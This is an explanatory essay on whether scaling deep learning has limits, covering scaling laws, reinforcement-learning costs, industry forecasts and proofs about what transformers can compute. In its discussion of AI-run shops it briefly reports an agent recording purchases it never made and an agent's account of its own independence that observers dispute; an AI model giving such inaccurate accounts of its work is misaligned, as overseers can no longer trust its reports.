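# Whether some tasks lie beyond any scaling of deep learning, and how to judge claims that a little more progress will suffice

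## What scaling is, and five ways a task can be out of reach

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which developers train neural networks on large collections of examples. A neural network is a program made of many layers of simple arithmetic units. Scaling means improving such a system by giving it more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), more training data or more computation, without changing its basic design. This approach produced ChatGPT and its competitors, and the companies behind them still spend heavily on it.

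Researchers disagree about how far scaling can go. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, said before leaving Meta in 2025 that scaling language models would not by itself lead to human-level AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sees about a 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing. Both remarks appear in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an overview from the news site Transformer. The article found little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, but it also found several well-funded startups betting that scaling will not be enough.

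### Networks, transformers and language models

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". The network computes the output through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple rule to the sum. One common rule replaces negative sums with zero, so a unit with two inputs computes max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b are parameters. A single unit can do very little. In their 2021 Turing lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton attributed the power of deep networks to the way features in one layer combine into more abstract features in the next.

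Training sets a network's parameters. They start out random, so the network's first answers are useless. The training program measures how wrong each answer is, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, shifts all the parameters slightly in those directions, and repeats. Once training ends, the parameters normally stay fixed while the network is used. A user can put new facts into the input, but this doesn't change the parameters.

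Nearly all current language models use the transformer, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a list of numbers. Its central operation, attention, lets each token use information from others. The network computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares one token's query with the keys of the other tokens, converts the matches into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values. In "the clerk closed the shop because she was ill", the token "she" might give most of its weight to "clerk" and almost none to "shop". A transformer stacks many layers of this operation.

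A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, almost always a transformer, that developers train first to predict the next token of a text and then to be useful. To generate text, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one, appends it and runs the network again. The training for usefulness began mostly with people rewarding the answers they liked. It increasingly relies on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward instead of by copying examples) on verifiable tasks, whose answers a program can check, such as code with tests or formal proofs. Models now commonly generate a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that becomes part of their input, before giving an answer.

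Fixed weights have practical consequences. Anthropic's report *Project Vend* (June 2025) describes a month in which one of its models, called Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days. The shop's history was too long for the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, so Claudius depended on notes. It could not use any part of that history that was missing from both the notes and the recent messages.

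### What developers now enlarge

The best-known way to scale a model is to add parameters. GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, had 1.5 billion of them and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion; Bengio and colleagues judged the larger model's text noticeably better. Developers also scale the training data, and have gone from selected web pages to most of the public internet and large numbers of digitized books. The computation needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. Developers can estimate the improvement in advance from a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts how a model's average prediction error falls as its size and data grow.

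Developers now scale up three other things too. They run more reinforcement learning, on more practice tasks. They allow more computation per answer, so a model can write a longer chain of thought or make several attempts. They also extend the scaffold, the ordinary software that gives a model tools, memory and checks. The second International AI Safety Report (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training.

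This widening makes "scaling" ambiguous. A model with a search engine and a calculator can do things that the network alone cannot, but somebody has to design that scaffold, so improving it is not scaling in the strict sense. Companies that promise progress from "more of the same" usually include the scaffold, while critics who say that scaling will fail often mean only the network.

### Five meanings of "AI cannot do this"

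In the strongest sense, a task is out of reach when no computer can do it. Alan Turing gave the classic example in 1936: deciding, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program, H, could always do this correctly. One could then write a second program, D, that takes a program's code and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own code as input. D then does the opposite: it runs forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own code, either output from H is wrong, so H cannot exist. The proof applies to every computer, including those that run neural networks. However, a program may still give the right answer in many of the cases people care about.

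A task can also be impossible with the information given. During the office shop's second phase, an employee reported seeing several people take items from the fridge without paying. Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, though it had no way of knowing who they were. No shopkeeper, however intelligent, could have named them from that report, so a larger model would not help without more information, such as camera footage.

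A third claim is that this design cannot do the task at any size. A clear example is the simplest form of the perceptron, a network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised in the late 1950s. It connects its inputs directly to an output unit, which gives 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t and 0 otherwise. No choice of weights and threshold makes it give 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With both inputs at 0, the sum is 0 and the answer must be 0, so t cannot be negative. With one input on, the answer must be 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. Their sum is then greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit wrongly gives 1 when both inputs are on. Adding more output units alongside the first doesn't help, because the same contradiction applies to each, but adding a layer between input and output removes it. Mathematicians have also proved limits for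 transformers under stated conditions, but the broad claims about today's models are mostly judgments. Yuan Cao, who left DeepMind and co-founded a company that combines language models with symbolic rules, told the publication Transformer that an LLM is a very dense net which always has some holes. His claim is about the design at any size, and so far it rests on an analogy.

Sometimes the design could do the task, but only with more data or money than anyone can supply. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes this point about rare facts, which take a prohibitive number of training examples to learn. To use invented figures, if a network has to be trained on a fact a hundred times to retain it, and the fact appears on one page in ten billion, training needs a trillion pages.

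In the weakest sense, a task is out of reach if no deep learning system has done it yet. In 2021 Bengio and colleagues described the use of deep learning for tasks that need a deliberate sequence of steps as "still in its infancy". By February 2026, according to the International AI Safety Report, leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The 2021 description was accurate, but it would have been a poor guide to what would stay out of reach.

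Of these five claims, only the claim that the design is limited clearly gives a reason to build a different kind of system. If no computer can do a task, the replacement will fail at it too. If information is missing, somebody has to supply it. The lack of success so far is equally consistent with success next year and with a permanent barrier.

Whether high cost is a reason to prefer a new design is debatable. It is a reason if another kind of learner needs far less training, as people often do. The Transformer article's author learned to drive in about 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. But Waymo's cars can drive, because a company was willing to pay for the miles, and more such tasks come within reach as budgets grow and prices fall. Some costs can also be avoided cheaply. For example, the same network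 can read the rare fact if its scaffold includes a search engine.

Serious authors mix these meanings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* derives the "innate theoretical ceilings of LLM scaling" from limits of computation, information and learning, although a limit of computation or information would apply equally to any successor to the LLM. The Turing lecture also mixes them. It says deep learning has fundamental deficiencies that "cannot be overcome by scaling alone", and lists three directions for improvement. The first deficiency, the need for too many examples, is a matter of cost. The second, poor adaptation when conditions change, could be a matter of cost or of design. The third, weakness at step-by-step reasoning, turned out to be largely a matter of time, though a defender of the lecture can fairly reply that scaling *alone* did not fix it, because reinforcement learning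 and chains of thought were additions.

### What the opposite claim has to contain

A prediction that a little more progress will suffice can be checked only if it names a task, a standard of success, a date and a method. The method has to be scaling up existing systems. Otherwise, a company could invent an entirely new kind of system and credit scaling with the result.

Real predictions rarely have all four. In its first report on the office shop, Anthropic was specific about method, saying that better scaffolding and general improvements in models would probably fix many of the failures, but it gave no date beyond saying that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon". A year later, Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, which built and ran the shop with Anthropic, gave tasks and dates. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reported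 that Petersson put AI at zero years from taking over a vending-machine business, about two from something like Walmart and about five from health care. Petersson gave no method for getting there, and no standard by which an observer in 2028 could tell whether AI had taken over a Walmart.

The sentence "AI will soon run a small shop unaided" has the same gaps, and Andon Labs' experiments provide several ways to fill them.

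Whether the sentence is true depends first on the task. It is close to true of a small office shop but, so far, false of a shop on a street. The original office shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for checkout, and Andon Labs' staff restocked it and acted as the wholesaler. It lost money. Anthropic wrote in its second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared, by which time there were also machines in New York and London. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes Andon Market in San Francisco, where an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, received $100,000, a corporate credit card, a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and two human employees to manage. By September 2026 the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, according to an SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A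 Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), who found no other customers there on a sunny weekday afternoon.

The standard matters at least as much. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of more than $14,000 for seven vending machines, and notes that these are not profits. For the street shop, five months' rent comes to $37,500, nearly all of the fall in its balance, so a verdict on Luna's management depends on whether rent counts against it. Petersson uses "unaided" to mean that no human makes the decisions, though people still stack the shelves. Even on that reading, the evidence conflicts. A post in Luna's voice, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, describes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and a human "Board" for the cases where the agent gets stuck. The SFGate reporter thought people had to rubber-stamp every decision,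 and one of the clerks said, "It's almost like I'm running the store." *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had to be reminded of a policy it had written itself before it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, and the clerk and the reporter each saw only part of the operation. Records of who made each decision would be better evidence than any of these accounts.

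A standard also has to specify the conditions, because the same system can meet it in an average week and fail it in a bad one. Petersson said at a conference that he did not think humans could do much better at running the office vending machine. Before the conference, about 25 Fortune editors and reporters tested another of his company's agents by having it buy supplies for the attendees, and it received dozens of requests at once. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and bought everything the night before the conference.

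The claim can never be proved wrong while it says "soon", because that word sets no deadline. If "soon" becomes "by the end of 2025", the claim roughly holds for an office shop that seldom has a losing week and has people to help it. If the claim is that a street shop will cover its costs by September 2026, Andon Market is a failed attempt. Nobody knows yet whether the claim will hold by the end of 2027, but it can be checked then.

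That leaves the method, where the improvement at the office shop is hard to interpret because too much changed at once. Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, none of them specially trained to keep shop. In the same months it added a customer database, a web browser and a display of what each item had cost. It also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic ranked among the most effective changes, and added a second agent as chief executive, which may have done more harm than good. The customers had also grown tired of haggling. Even then the agents needed "a great deal of human support", some of it to get them out of trouble with customers, and Claudius could not pay for stock without a person. The second phase supports the prediction if "more of the same" includes new tools and written procedures. If it means only a more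 capable model, the second phase doesn't show whether the prediction is right. To test that, Anthropic would have to run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old ones, and compare the revenue.

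## The argument that more of the same will suffice

The case for scaling is an extrapolation that rests on three claims. The first is that a language model's prediction error falls by a predictable amount when developers give it more parameters, data and computation. The second is that the model can do more as the error falls. The third is that developers will be able to pay for further scaling for years to come. If all three are true, larger models will eventually do most of what today's models can't. Hundreds of controlled training runs support the first claim. The evidence for the second is patchier, and the third depends on forecasts of the supply of chips, money and text.

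### What a hundredfold rise in computation buys

Developers measure prediction error as loss. The loss at each step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 100% gives a loss of 0, 50% gives 0.69 and 1% gives 4.6. The loss in a scaling law is the average over a large amount of text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula to the results:

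L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the average loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure, for example, which word follows "she bought a". A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. The constants A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

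The team then built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table shows the formula's results for Chinchilla and for a model with ten times as many parameters and training tokens, calculated once with the published constants and once with the constants from a later correction.

| | Published: 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | Published: ten times both | Corrected: 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | Corrected: ten times both |
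|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (unavoidable) | 1.690 | 1.690 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| A/Nᵃ (limited size) | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| B/Dᵇ (limited data) | 0.163 | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so increasing both N and D tenfold takes a hundred times the computation. With the published constants, this lowers the loss by about 6%. The probability that the model typically gives to the right token rises from 14% to 16%, and a perfect predictor would reach only 18%. The avoidable part of the loss halves, from 0.25 to 0.12, and halving it again would take roughly another hundredfold increase in computation.

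Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), of the research group Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the original data points from a chart in *Chinchilla Scaling* and found that the published constants fitted them badly. This was partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. The corrected constants put the unavoidable loss higher, which leaves the larger model with only a little over half as much avoidable loss as the published constants implied. It is well established that error falls with scale over the range researchers have measured, but the level at which it stops falling is much less certain.

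Chinchilla was also a test of the method. From experiments on models of at most 16 billion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues correctly predicted that a 70-billion-parameter model trained on more data would beat DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and had used the same amount of computation. Until then, developers had followed a scaling law from 2020 that recommended putting most of any extra computation into size. With ten times the computation, they were to use 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the data. So for two years companies could rely on the error to fall even though they were using computation wastefully. Even the newer rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, only gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, many developers now train smaller models on far more text because small models are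 cheaper to run.

### From lower error to new abilities

For any given ability, most tokens in a text are irrelevant. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and that a model goes from failing at arithmetic to being fairly good at it, raising the probability it gives the right answer from 10% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by 2.2, but the average over all the text falls by only 0.002. Conversely, the whole improvement of 0.12 in the worked example could come from better guesses at names and stock phrases, with no change in arithmetic.

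A score can also stay the same while the loss on the test itself falls. In a multiple-choice exam, only the model's top answer counts. If the probability the model gives the right answer rises from 5% to 20% while a wrong answer stays at 40%, the loss on that question falls by about 1.4, but the model still gets it wrong.

In *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, Marín (2025) tested OPT and Pythia, two families of openly available models with 70 million to 30 billion parameters. On mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the score stayed at 19–20% at every size, below the 25% expected from guessing, while the loss fell by 31%. On plain arithmetic, the score rose from 2.4% to 31%. He concluded that making these models larger than one or two billion parameters barely improved their performance on tasks that depend on knowledge.

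The measurements are less reliable than the conclusion. Marín used 250 questions per task, and in his paper's second experiment two of the OPT models start from MMLU scores of 50% and 44%, which are hard to reconcile with the 19–20% in the first. His results also don't support his interpretation that the models grew more confident in wrong answers. If his loss refers to the answer letter, a model that spread its probability evenly over the four letters would have a loss of 1.39. His models' loss fell from 3.1 to 2.1 as they got larger, still above 1.39, so the larger ones may mainly have learned that the reply should be a letter.

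Even if the flat line is real, it is weak evidence about today's systems. The largest model tested had about a sixth as many parameters as GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Marín ran the experiments in January 2024 and notes that current designs are considerably more complex. Most importantly, a score at chance doesn't show whether the ability would appear in a larger model or never appear. The later Olympiad results show that language models can do far harder mathematics. But those systems also relied on reinforcement learning and chains of thought, so their results don't refute the narrower claim that adding parameters alone would not have been enough.

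Chinchilla, however, scored 67.5% on the full MMLU exam, more than 7 points above Gopher, although the published formula puts their losses close together, at 1.94 and 1.99. Lower loss has usually brought new abilities, but developers can't use the formula to predict which ones.

### Whether chips, money and text will keep up

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a hundredfold increase takes just under three years. The largest training run in its estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 850 times as many as Chinchilla's.

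Growth in the supply of AI chips has slowed. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew at a rate of roughly sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI also sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. At 2.5-fold a year, a hundredfold increase would take about five years.

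The leading companies have grown faster than this by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grows around fourfold a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This growth can't continue indefinitely, because a company that starts with a tenth of the world's AI chips and grows fourfold a year, while the total grows 2.5-fold, would need all of them within five years. Money is also a limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* included a projection that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings. Epoch AI has nonetheless judged that the obstacles of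 computing, power and data can be overcome up to 2030, in a study that Google DeepMind commissioned.

Developers may run short of text before they run short of chips. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that people have published the equivalent of about 300 trillion usable tokens, and that developers would be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032. Chinchilla's training used 1.4 trillion tokens, and under the same recipe each hundredfold increase in computation requires ten times as many. Two such increases would raise the requirement to 140 trillion tokens, and a third would raise it to 1,400 trillion, nearly five times the stock. Fortune (2024) reported that the same group had earlier expected high-quality text to run out in 2026, and postponed the date partly because developers had learned to train on the same text several times.

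### The price of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning eases the shortage of text, because a model that practises on verifiable tasks produces its own training material. It also replaced initial training as the main area of growth. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how OpenAI increased its initial training a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, but only another tenfold for GPT-4.5, which it soon retired.

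The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, in November 2025, that this new source of growth was nearly exhausted. He started from two charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. When o1 used 100 times as much computation per answer, its score on AIME, a mathematics contest for school students, rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much computation for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. In both cases, each tenfold increase in computation raised the score by a steady amount, but that amount was about half as large for reinforcement learning. Raising the score from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would therefore take 10,000 times as much computation. The training curve of o1's successor, o3, is consistent with this, as four tenfold increases took its score from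 about 26% to 88%.

Ord then compared this with the older kind of scaling, in which each new GPT generation used about 100 times more computation for initial training than the last. Other researchers had estimated that using 1,000 times more computation per answer would bring a similar gain. Reinforcement learning would need twice as many tenfold increases as that, or a millionfold increase in total.

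The early gains were cheap only because companies began with so little reinforcement learning. If it adds 1% to the cost of training, ten times as much adds about 10%. Once it costs as much as the initial training, as xAI suggested it already did for Grok 4, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning before this became too expensive. After that, companies would have to let models think for longer, which adds to the cost of every answer.

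Ord's estimate depends heavily on one mathematics contest and one company's charts, since other developers keep theirs private. He also assumes that models will keep learning as little from each unit of reinforcement learning as they did in 2025. Progress since then has been fast. The Argentine news site Infobae reported that the best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games new to the models, rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 81.2% in November with the same minimal scaffold. Developers have not disclosed how much reinforcement learning went into those models, so the rise doesn't show which of his numbers, if any, was wrong. The remaining route is also still open, since Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

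### Two earlier forecasts

In 2021 Neil Thompson of MIT and colleagues examined image recognition and found that the computation needed had grown with about the ninth power of the improvement, so halving the error rate took around 500 times the computation. They estimated that training a system to 5% error on ImageNet, a standard test, would cost about $100 billion, and concluded that deep learning would have to become more efficient or slow down. The steep rise in computation they found agrees with the Chinchilla formula. So far, though, it has been a poor reason to expect a general slowdown, because researchers did make training more efficient and companies spent far more than before.

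In her 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra assumed the opposite, that computation would eventually be enough. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, using several comparisons with biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain. She then projected when developers could afford that much, with a central estimate in the 2050s.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's inputs with what happened. She was close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. Her estimate was far too low for algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. She assumed about 30% a year, based mainly on one study of image recognition, while Epoch AI's later data suggest about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year makes training 3.7 times as efficient,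 and 200% makes it 243 times as efficient. The article concludes that her forecast of the 2050s no longer looks plausible. This is still a prediction, because nobody has yet built the system whose date she was forecasting.

Her mistake made the forecast too cautious, which is encouraging for anyone who expects AGI soon, but it also complicates the case for scaling. In the same data, the computation available for training grew 3.6-fold a year and its efficiency threefold. So nearly half of the combined growth, on a logarithmic scale, came from new methods, which are not scaling in the strict sense.

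### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known historical argument for relying on computation in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that researchers repeatedly try to build human knowledge into their systems, which helps at first, but then progress stalls and a general method that uses more computation outperforms them. He found this lesson bitter because researchers want their own insight to matter. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat those that imitated human understanding. Go, speech recognition and computer vision followed the same pattern.

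The record he describes is a good reason to distrust claims that a machine needs a particular piece of human-designed structure, but a weaker reason to think that transformers trained on text will suffice, because they are only one of the methods that benefit from computation. David Silver, who studied under Sutton, can appeal to the bitter lesson as well as OpenAI can. He led the work on AlphaZero, which beat the best chess programs without seeing any human games. The publication Transformer reports that he has raised over $1 billion for a company that will train systems by trial and error alone, without human text.

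### What the heads of laboratories say about method

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defends the strongest version of the argument. In February 2026, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he restated a hypothesis he had written down in 2017. He said that clever new techniques don't matter very much compared with the amount of computation, the quantity, quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, a training goal that keeps working at any scale, and numerical stability. He added that reinforcement learning now improves as initial training did, with scores rising in proportion to the logarithm of training time. Amodei sees dependable progress in this pattern, while Ord, whose charts show the same shape, stresses that each further gain requires ten times the resources of the last.

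Based on earlier GPT models, Amodei also expects abilities to spread beyond the tasks used in training. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text, while GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the web and began to generalize. He expects the same as reinforcement learning moves from mathematics contests to a wide range of work. He still has doubts about tasks that nobody can easily check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. However, his list allows changes that a critic would call new methods. For example, he counts the switch from predicting text to earning rewards as another goal that scales.

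The position of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is less clear. In January 2025 he wrote that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI", which OpenAI defines, as TIME noted, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In March 2026 he said he would bet that there was another new architecture to find, as big an advance as transformers had been over earlier networks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, treated this as an admission of defeat in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. The quotation doesn't support that reading, because Altman was answering a question about undervalued research, and a better design can exist without the present one being a dead end. A month earlier he had told Stanford students that those in their second year would graduate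 into a world with AGI, according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026). Later in 2026 he called betting against the scaling of LLMs "quite misguided", The Decoder reported.

Demis Hassabis defines AGI more demandingly, as a system with every cognitive ability that people have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. A system could meet OpenAI's definition and fall well short of his, so Hassabis and Altman differ partly because they mean different things by AGI. In January 2026 Hassabis told an audience at Davos that AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs". The gaps he saw were learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. He gives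 even odds that big ideas are missing, which leaves an even chance that existing techniques will reach AGI with "some innovation".

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and helped to start the deep learning boom in 2012, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He says the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

All four men run companies whose funding depends on their being right, and Sutskever's was founded to pursue its own research. A survey of 475 specialists by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence is less subject to this conflict of interest. Infobae reports that 76% of them thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to lead to AGI. They answered in March 2025, a year before the best models scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 and 20 months before those scores passed 80%.

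## What has been proved about what transformers cannot compute

The case for scaling assumes that a larger transformer could in principle do what a smaller one can't. The equivalent assumption is false for the simplest perceptron, since no choice of weights lets it detect that exactly one of two inputs is on. Mathematicians have found a similar limit on how many sequential steps a transformer can do before it produces a token.

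### A fixed number of rounds

A transformer's layers work in sequence, but each layer processes all the tokens at once. A model with 80 layers does 80 rounds of work whether its input is ten tokens long or ten million, though each round takes more work when the input is longer.

Complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem needs, compare such a network to a circuit of logic gates. A NOT gate reverses its input. An AND gate gives 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate gives 1 if at least one is, and a majority gate gives 1 if more than half of them are. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of these gates can solve when their depth stays the same however long the input gets and their number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³.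 Circuits within these limits can still add, multiply and sort long lists of numbers.

The main theorem is that a transformer of fixed depth, working in a single pass, can solve only problems in TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) sketch the proof in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. They replace each operation in a layer with a small circuit that gives the same result. Attention is the hardest operation to replace because it averages over n tokens, which takes majority gates, but a circuit of some fixed depth c can still do everything that one layer does. Joined end to end, the circuits for L layers have a depth of at most c × L, and neither c nor L depends on the length of the input.

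The proof allows the precision of the numbers inside the network to grow in proportion to log n, where n is the number of tokens in the input. Real networks use a fixed number of digits, which makes them weaker, because when attention is split equally among the tokens, each share rounds to zero once n is large enough. With fixed precision, the theorem puts transformers in a smaller class, AC0, whose circuits have no majority gates and can't determine whether a long string contains more 1s than 0s. The TC0 limit is close to exact, because transformers can solve every problem in TC0 if the lists of numbers that represent tokens can get longer as the input does.

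### Following five cups

Suppose a ball is hidden under one of five cups in a row, and the task is to find its final position from a list of swaps. The ball starts in position 1, and the swaps are: 1 and 3, 3 and 5, 2 and 4, 5 and 2. The ball moves to position 3, then to 5, stays there during the third swap, and ends in position 2. This method takes one step per swap, so a network that used one layer for each step would run out of layers on a long list.

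A network can work faster by combining the shuffles in pairs, all at the same time, and then combining the results. This works because two shuffles in a row have the same effect as some single shuffle.

| Starting position | After shuffles 1 and 2 | | Position before shuffle 3 | After shuffles 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | | 4 | 5 |
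| 5 | 3 | | 5 | 2 |

A ball in position 1 moves to 5 in the left half of the table and then from 5 to 2 in the right half, as before. Each round of combining halves the number of shuffles, so a thousand shuffles take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The number of rounds is far smaller than the number of shuffles, but it still grows with the input, and a fixed-depth network has a fixed number of rounds.

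The class NC1 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. It includes everything in TC0. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that following five cups is among the hardest problems in NC1, so if a TC0 circuit could do it, TC0 circuits could solve everything in NC1. Most specialists believe they can't. If that is right, no transformer of fixed depth can follow five cups through arbitrarily long series of rearrangements in one pass. TC0 circuits can follow four cups through a series of any length, because the rearrangements of four objects break down into simple counting steps. Those of five objects do not, which is also why equations of the fifth degree have no general formula.

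Extra width does not overcome this limit. A wider network has more units in each layer, so it does more work per round, but it has no more rounds. TC0 already allows for this extra work, because the number of gates may grow as n² or even n¹⁰⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that, if the classes differ, the width would have to grow faster than every such power. One crude solution would be a network wide enough to store the answer to every possible series of shuffles, but five cups can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are about 4 × 10⁴¹ series of only 20 shuffles.

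### Adding layers

Developers who scale a transformer usually make it deeper as well as wider, and the added depth does help. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that repeats a block of layers can recognize any regular language if the number of repeats grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. A regular language is any pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check by reading one symbol at a time. The cup game qualifies because the machine only has to remember where the ball is.

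The same depth is enough for graph connectivity, the problem of deciding from a list of roads between towns whether there is a route from one town to another. After one round, the network can mark every pair of towns joined by a route of at most two roads, then at most four after the next round, then eight. If standard conjectures hold, fixed-depth transformers cannot solve this problem for maps of every size either. Graph connectivity matters more than the cups problem because following a long chain of logical inferences has the same structure.

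An ordinary transformer with enough layers can match a repeating one up to some length of input. Merrill and Sabharwal calculated that 32 layers, as in some small open models, are enough for regular languages on inputs of up to 107 symbols and for connectivity on maps of up to 128 towns. With 80 layers, the limits rise to 440,000 symbols and 2.1 billion towns. Each doubling of the input requires about four more layers for regular languages and two for connectivity.

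If TC0 and NC1 differ, then for any given transformer there is a series of shuffles too long for it to follow in one pass. But for any given length, there is a transformer, not especially deep, that can follow the series. The simplest perceptron's limits, by contrast, can't be overcome by making it larger. Anyone who uses the cup problem to argue that a practical task is out of reach therefore has to show that the task needs more steps in a row than the layers of an affordable model can provide.

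### Writing out the steps

A chain of thought removes the limit in a different way. The network still does a fixed number of rounds for each token, but it produces many tokens, and each one becomes part of the input for the next. In the cup game, the model can write down the ball's position after every shuffle, such as 3, 5, 5, 2. To produce the next number, it only has to find the last position it wrote and look up the next shuffle, which takes the same few rounds however long the series is.

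How much this adds depends on the number of written steps. If that number grows in proportion to log n, the transformer stays within TC0, as Kolaitis and Sengupta report. If it can grow as a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the input length. P includes finding the shortest route on a map and testing whether a number is prime. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can compute anything that any computer can.

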